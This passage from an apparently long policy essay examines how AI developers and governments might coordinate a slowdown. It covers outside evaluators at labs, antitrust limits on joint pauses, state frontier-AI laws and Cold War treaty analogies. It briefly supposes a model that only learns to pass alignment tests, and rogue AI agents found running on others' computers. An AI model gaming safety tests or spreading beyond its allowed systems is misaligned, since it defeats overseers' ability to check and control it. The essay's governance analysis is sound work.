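METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting these conditions. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AISI. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with the letter. Each company has committed at least $1 billion to building new safeguards, so Accenture has a large business interest in the company it will evaluate. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI looks a lot like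 contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR is too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's November reports, published after he wrote this, suggest that it is willing to contradict its host, but they do not answer his point about authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

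Government support could supply some of that authority. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could help with the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Giving evaluators authority would not settle what they should measure. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to seize control. A model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass such tests. Inconsistent methods also make results hard to compare, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out, according to EconoTimes.

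For now, evaluators are better at checking conduct than at certifying safety. They can establish whether a company ran the monitoring it promised, delayed a training run, or ignored a warning from its staff. Rivals need this evidence before they make the same sacrifices. But it exists only for companies that give evaluators access, and no major Chinese developer has announced a comparable programme.

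### Would a joint pause break antitrust law?

Even if American developers trusted each other completely, antitrust law could still be a problem. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a joint pause could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence.

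A good motive may not be enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court could distinguish a short pause to fix a dangerous model from a permanent ban on bidding, but no company can be sure that it would.

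The risk varies with the kind of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, sharing incidents and safety methods, pooling computing power, setting standards and pausing together. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suspects they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

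He discusses four remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research the more lenient rule of reason. It currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would admit those that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review.
- Congress could write an exemption for AI safety information, like the one it created for cyber threats in 2015.
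- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

Only Congress can reliably protect a joint pause. New guidelines would reassure companies about the two agencies, but they would not bind a court or stop a customer from suing. Guidelines might be enough for joint testing and incident reports, where the main obstacle is uncertainty.

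Any exemption would also attract companies that only wanted less competition. A slowdown that every leading company joined could keep prices high and new features scarce, and customers would struggle to tell whether safety was the real reason. Felstead's time limits and outside review are therefore essential to the proposal.

Antitrust law explains only part of why developers have failed to slow down together. It does not stop a company from giving evaluators access or delaying its own model.

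### Who responds when prevention fails?

Nearly all of these measures are meant to prevent accidents. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies focus on tests, release decisions and limits on use, and neglect how organisations would respond together if those safeguards failed.

Mengesha thinks the gap is predictable because one company would pay for work that benefits many. Suppose emergency exercises would cost one developer $10 million to organise and would save each of ten companies $2 million. The exercises would save $20 million in all, but no company would pay for them alone because each would save only $2 million.

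Mengesha proposes adapting three practices from nuclear safety, pandemic planning and critical infrastructure protection: commitments made in advance, shared protocols and permanent forums for coordination. Organisations would also exchange notes on which events would trigger their decisions, how they make those decisions and what they would do.

For example, a developer might write that if it found its agents running on someone else's computers, its security chief would revoke the agents' access within an hour and warn the major cloud companies. A cloud company might then reveal that it would not shut down a customer's machines without a court order. The two companies would discover, before an emergency, that their plans were incompatible.

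Such notes would especially suit organisations with different values. Two companies can disagree about whether rogue agents are an early sign of catastrophe or an ordinary security failure, and still agree on whom to call about them. The incident channel between the American and Chinese governments is an early version of this.

### Where the law replaces agreement

A law can make companies follow a common practice they never agreed to. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, but it has to obey the law in any American state where it does business. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws that three states have passed on large frontier developers.

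| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

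Developers can hardly run a separate safety programme for each state, so the strictest rule on each subject may become the national standard. A company that must tell New York about an incident within three days gains nothing by waiting fifteen days to tell California. Illinois goes furthest by legally requiring the outside audits that six companies promised in the White House accord.

These laws require companies to disclose their choices but mostly do not restrict them. They set no common threshold at which training must stop and no limit on the speed of development. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the law begins to apply. That fine would do little to deter a company that expected to gain $200 million, so the deterrent would have to come mainly from bad publicity. Developers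 with yearly revenue below $500 million are exempt from these duties in New York, however capable their models are.

Federal law could replace the state laws with stronger or weaker rules. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced models through a government testing programme before releasing them. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would give the government less power. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

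The most important difference between the two bills is who bears the burden of proof. Nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control, so whoever bears the burden will often fail to meet it. Most models whose safety is in doubt will therefore be released if the government must prove them dangerous, but delayed if the developer must prove them safe.

A federal law that ordered a slowdown would also remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with each other. It would bind every American developer, including those that now object, but not Moonshot's engineers in Beijing. Congress could forbid American companies from hosting a Chinese open-weight model, but people could still download the weights and run it themselves.

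## What do past agreements between rivals show?

Congress can bind American developers and Beijing can bind Chinese ones, but to bind both, governments that distrust each other would have to make an agreement and keep it. Washington and Moscow took part in four attempts at this kind of agreement between 1946 and 1987, with very different results.

| | Shared values? | What each stood to lose | Could they check compliance? | Result |
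|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | The US, its atomic monopoly; the Soviet Union, its secrecy and its own bomb | Only through inspections that Stalin would not accept | No agreement |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No, but both wanted less radioactive fallout | Little, since both could test underground | Yes, from outside each other's borders | Testing moved underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Only on paper | The Soviet Union, a weapons programme it was expanding | No | The Soviet Union signed and secretly cheated |
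| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No, but both wanted to keep the ozone layer | Some industrial costs | Fairly well | Production of the chemicals nearly ended |

The two governments had incompatible political values throughout, so shared values cannot explain why the test ban and the ozone agreement worked.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of the scientists who had built them wanted an international body to take over the technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drew up that March. A UN authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread those plants among several countries, so that no country would have a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

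President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end. Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

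Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months, though only the United States had any at that point, and each country would punish its own violators. By the middle of the year, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority had no effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own files, describes how he began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Yet in October 1946 Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international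 control was necessary". Xi may well be more sincere when he calls for human control of AI, but a leader can call for control without giving anything up.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet facilities to bomb. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) regard this as the main obstacle to arms control in general, because each side must see enough of the other's weapons to confirm compliance without seeing enough to threaten the other's security. AI inspections face the same trade-off.

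American officials were also too confident in their lead. Many expected their atomic monopoly to last many years, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them. The two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### The test ban

Talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1955 and soon stalled over inspections. The Americans and British insisted on them, while the Soviet Union said instruments outside its borders were enough, according to the diplomatic historians at ADST (2016). The IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year in December 1962, but the United States wanted more.

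The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree on how to check for them. Countries could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space from a distance, but experts doubted that they could reliably detect underground ones, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but stopped insisting on a complete ban, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on 5 August, after one of the shortest negotiations in arms control history. The treaty provided for no international inspectors, and each country used its own instruments to check compliance.

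Fear helped produce the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war the previous autumn, and both wanted to stop contaminating the air. The treaty reduced fallout, but neither side had to give up much, and the arms race continued because both could keep developing weapons through underground tests.

France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere a year later. The treaty survived, probably because neither country was close to overtaking the superpowers. An AI developer that stayed outside a safety agreement, by contrast, might be only months behind the developers that joined.

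A limit on the largest training runs would resemble the test ban, because outsiders have some chance of noticing such runs. It would give developers a reason to put more effort into better algorithms and smaller runs, just as the superpowers put more effort into underground tests. The limit could still delay AI progress if small runs advanced AI more slowly than large ones.

### The germ-weapons ban

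The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed it as it began a massive expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In his 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Milton Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production.

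Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian Soviet organisation, employed over 50,000 people. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for use in intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned how large it was only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

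The convention has no inspectors, and its permanent support unit had a staff of three when Wasil and colleagues wrote. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added inspections, partly to protect companies' secrets and partly because a country could still have hidden banned work at undeclared sites. Both objections would apply to AI. A secret AI project would also need far fewer than 50,000 people, though it would be harder to hide if it needed a very large data centre.

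Inspections alone are not enough to make governments comply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can demand access to a site at 12 hours' notice, and the government concerned cannot refuse. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The inspectors' organisation suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from harsher penalties.

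Like the germ-weapons ban, the American and Chinese promises about human control of military decisions come with no way to check them.

### The ozone agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to phasing out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Within a decade, global production and use of CFCs had fallen by over 80 per cent, according to Dugoua (2021). Governments reported their own production and trade, and a few large companies made much of the supply, so a big violation would have been hard to hide.

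The hole in the ozone layer was real, but some of those companies also had commercial reasons to want the agreement. DuPont, the American chemical company, had about a quarter of the world CFC market, and by 1980 it had patented a way to make a leading substitute (Dialogue Earth). Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont a better market for their replacements.

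Scholars disagree about whether good substitutes were available before the protocol or it prompted companies to develop them. The answer matters for AI because nobody yet has a highly capable system that is also known to be safe. If rules can encourage companies to develop one, governments needn't wait for it before regulating.

Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries that stayed out. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of complying. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett explains why the trade threat was believable. Sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them, so others may doubt a threat to impose them. But when some countries stop making CFCs, production can move to countries that haven't, so members had their own reason to block that trade. Once enough countries had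 joined, the rest did better by joining too, as in an assurance game. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members dissuaded it by hinting at trade restrictions.

A pact on AI could use trade in a similar way. If its members slowed down, customers would turn to faster developers elsewhere, so members would have a reason to block those developers' services. But they could hardly keep out open-weight models. The United States also has less left to threaten China with, because it already restricts chip sales.

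### Why many countries sign shallow agreements

No court can force a country to keep an agreement, so each member must find it worthwhile to stay. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled agreements that are stable because no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that when many countries share a resource, such agreements achieve little more than the countries would by acting separately.

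Barrett gives a simple version in a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Every unit that anyone cuts is worth 10 to each country. Cutting *q* units costs a country 0.125 × *q*², so each extra unit costs more than the one before. A country acting alone stops at 40 units, because another unit would cost it more than the 10 it would gain. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so each cuts 40 units times the number of members.

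| Members | Units each member cuts | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If all ten countries belong to the agreement, a country that leaves raises its net benefit from 20,000 to 32,600. It saves 19,800 in costs by cutting less, and loses 7,200 in benefits because of its own smaller cut and because the other nine respond by cutting less too. Countries keep leaving until three remain. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The three-member agreement achieves only about 12 per cent of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

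If the ten countries instead agreed to cut just 44 units each, a tenth more than they would alone, a country that went back to 40 would gain only 2. It would lose even that if the others cut slightly less in response. All ten could probably keep this agreement, but it would achieve about 2 per cent of the possible gain. Countries find it easy to stay in an agreement that requires little more than they would do anyway. When cooperation would add a lot, each country has to do much more than it would choose alone, so it gains more by leaving. The others would need a harsh punishment to deter it from leaving, and carrying that out would usually hurt them too.

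The AI summit declarations fit this pattern. Many governments have endorsed these voluntary declarations, but none has accepted a limit on how fast its developers may advance AI.

The Montreal Protocol seems to contradict Barrett, because it had many members and strict obligations. He replies in *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of the same report, that it may not have changed much. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that taking part would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits for $21 billion in costs. Taking the same measures alone would still have brought $1,373 billion in benefits. By those figures, it was in the United States' interest to act whatever other countries did, though their participation added about $2,200 billion to its benefits. Barrett's conclusion holds only if most of the other countries would also have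 acted alone. That is doubtful for the poorer countries, which wanted help with the costs.

The model offers some hope for AI because so few countries matter. If only two countries share the problem, both stay in the agreement, because each knows that if it leaves, the other will cut back its own efforts. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, made a successful treaty to stop hunters from killing fur seals at sea. The Americans and Russians, who controlled the breeding grounds, gave the others a share of the skins. Officials could board suspect ships, and a country that found a violation could end the treaty if the members couldn't agree on a remedy.

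However, a country that leaves Barrett's agreement only saves money, while one that left an AI agreement might also gain power over the countries that stayed. That would make leaving more tempting than one would expect from his numbers.

Governments' motives can also differ from those in the model. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) finds that more countries sign when leaders want to bind their successors, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. An American president who favoured AI safety might value a treaty for that reason, but a successor may be able to withdraw, as Trump did in 2018 from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme.

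### How far do the comparisons carry over?

Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Governments owned the bomb programmes, whereas private companies lead AI development. Even if two presidents agreed to limit AI, they could face companies, investors and customers who wanted to go faster. AI is also already a major commercial technology, while cheap atomic power was only a hope in 1946.

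Governments want to limit a rival's weapons without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology, a problem that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies for technology in general. Missiles have few civilian uses, so a treaty can simply limit how many each side has. But an AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them or help a spy exploit them.

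Compliance is also harder to check in AI than in nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements that required verification, but only two major ones elsewhere in arms control since the Second World War. The success of nuclear verification may therefore owe a lot to the nature of the weapons. The closest parallel in AI is large-scale training, and most methods for checking it are still untested.

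Diplomacy is also slow compared with AI. The test ban took eight years, while the American lead over China is measured in months. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) points out that the Soviet test of 1949 effectively ended the chance of a central atomic authority, and that the IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker. If AI follows the same course, governments may agree only on partial measures, and only after both sides have the dangerous capability.

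Amodei's comparison of an AI speed limit to missile treaties has another weakness. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, extra warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a cap. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop being useful. If there isn't one, governments would give up much more by accepting a cap on AI than they did by accepting a cap on missiles.

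Some differences might make agreement easier now. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in the 1940s and were less directly opposed, although American chip controls have since weakened the second claim. But the Baruch Plan failed even though Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do, so a visible AI disaster might not be enough to produce an agreement.

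*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that where governments cannot verify a promise, researchers turn to other lessons from the Cold War, such as shared norms, confidence-building measures and contact between experts. The incident channel between the United States and China is a confidence-building measure.

### What four cases cannot tell us

These four agreements are a poor guide to an AI agreement's chance of success because they are famous cases, chosen to illustrate different outcomes. Two of them worked reasonably well, but a fair sample would also include all the rivals who built up their weapons and never signed anything. Coe and Vaynman find that arms control has been "exceedingly rare" in history, so its success rate between rivals is probably much lower than half.

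Counting only signed treaties would mislead in the other direction. Barrett notes that countries have an excellent record of complying with the treaties they sign, but they may mainly sign treaties that require what they would be happy to do anyway. He quotes the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, who thought one could plausibly argue that, apart from the fur seal treaty, no international conservation agreement negotiated before 1970 had made a significant difference to fisheries and wildlife.

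Even the reason for a single failure can be uncertain. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single case whose outcome a large shock could have changed, and mention a historian's suggestion that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. They therefore give more weight to how officials reasoned than to the plan's failure. The records of Wallace's objection and Stalin's decisions help explain why these two governments could not agree, but they cannot show how often other governments in a similar position would agree.
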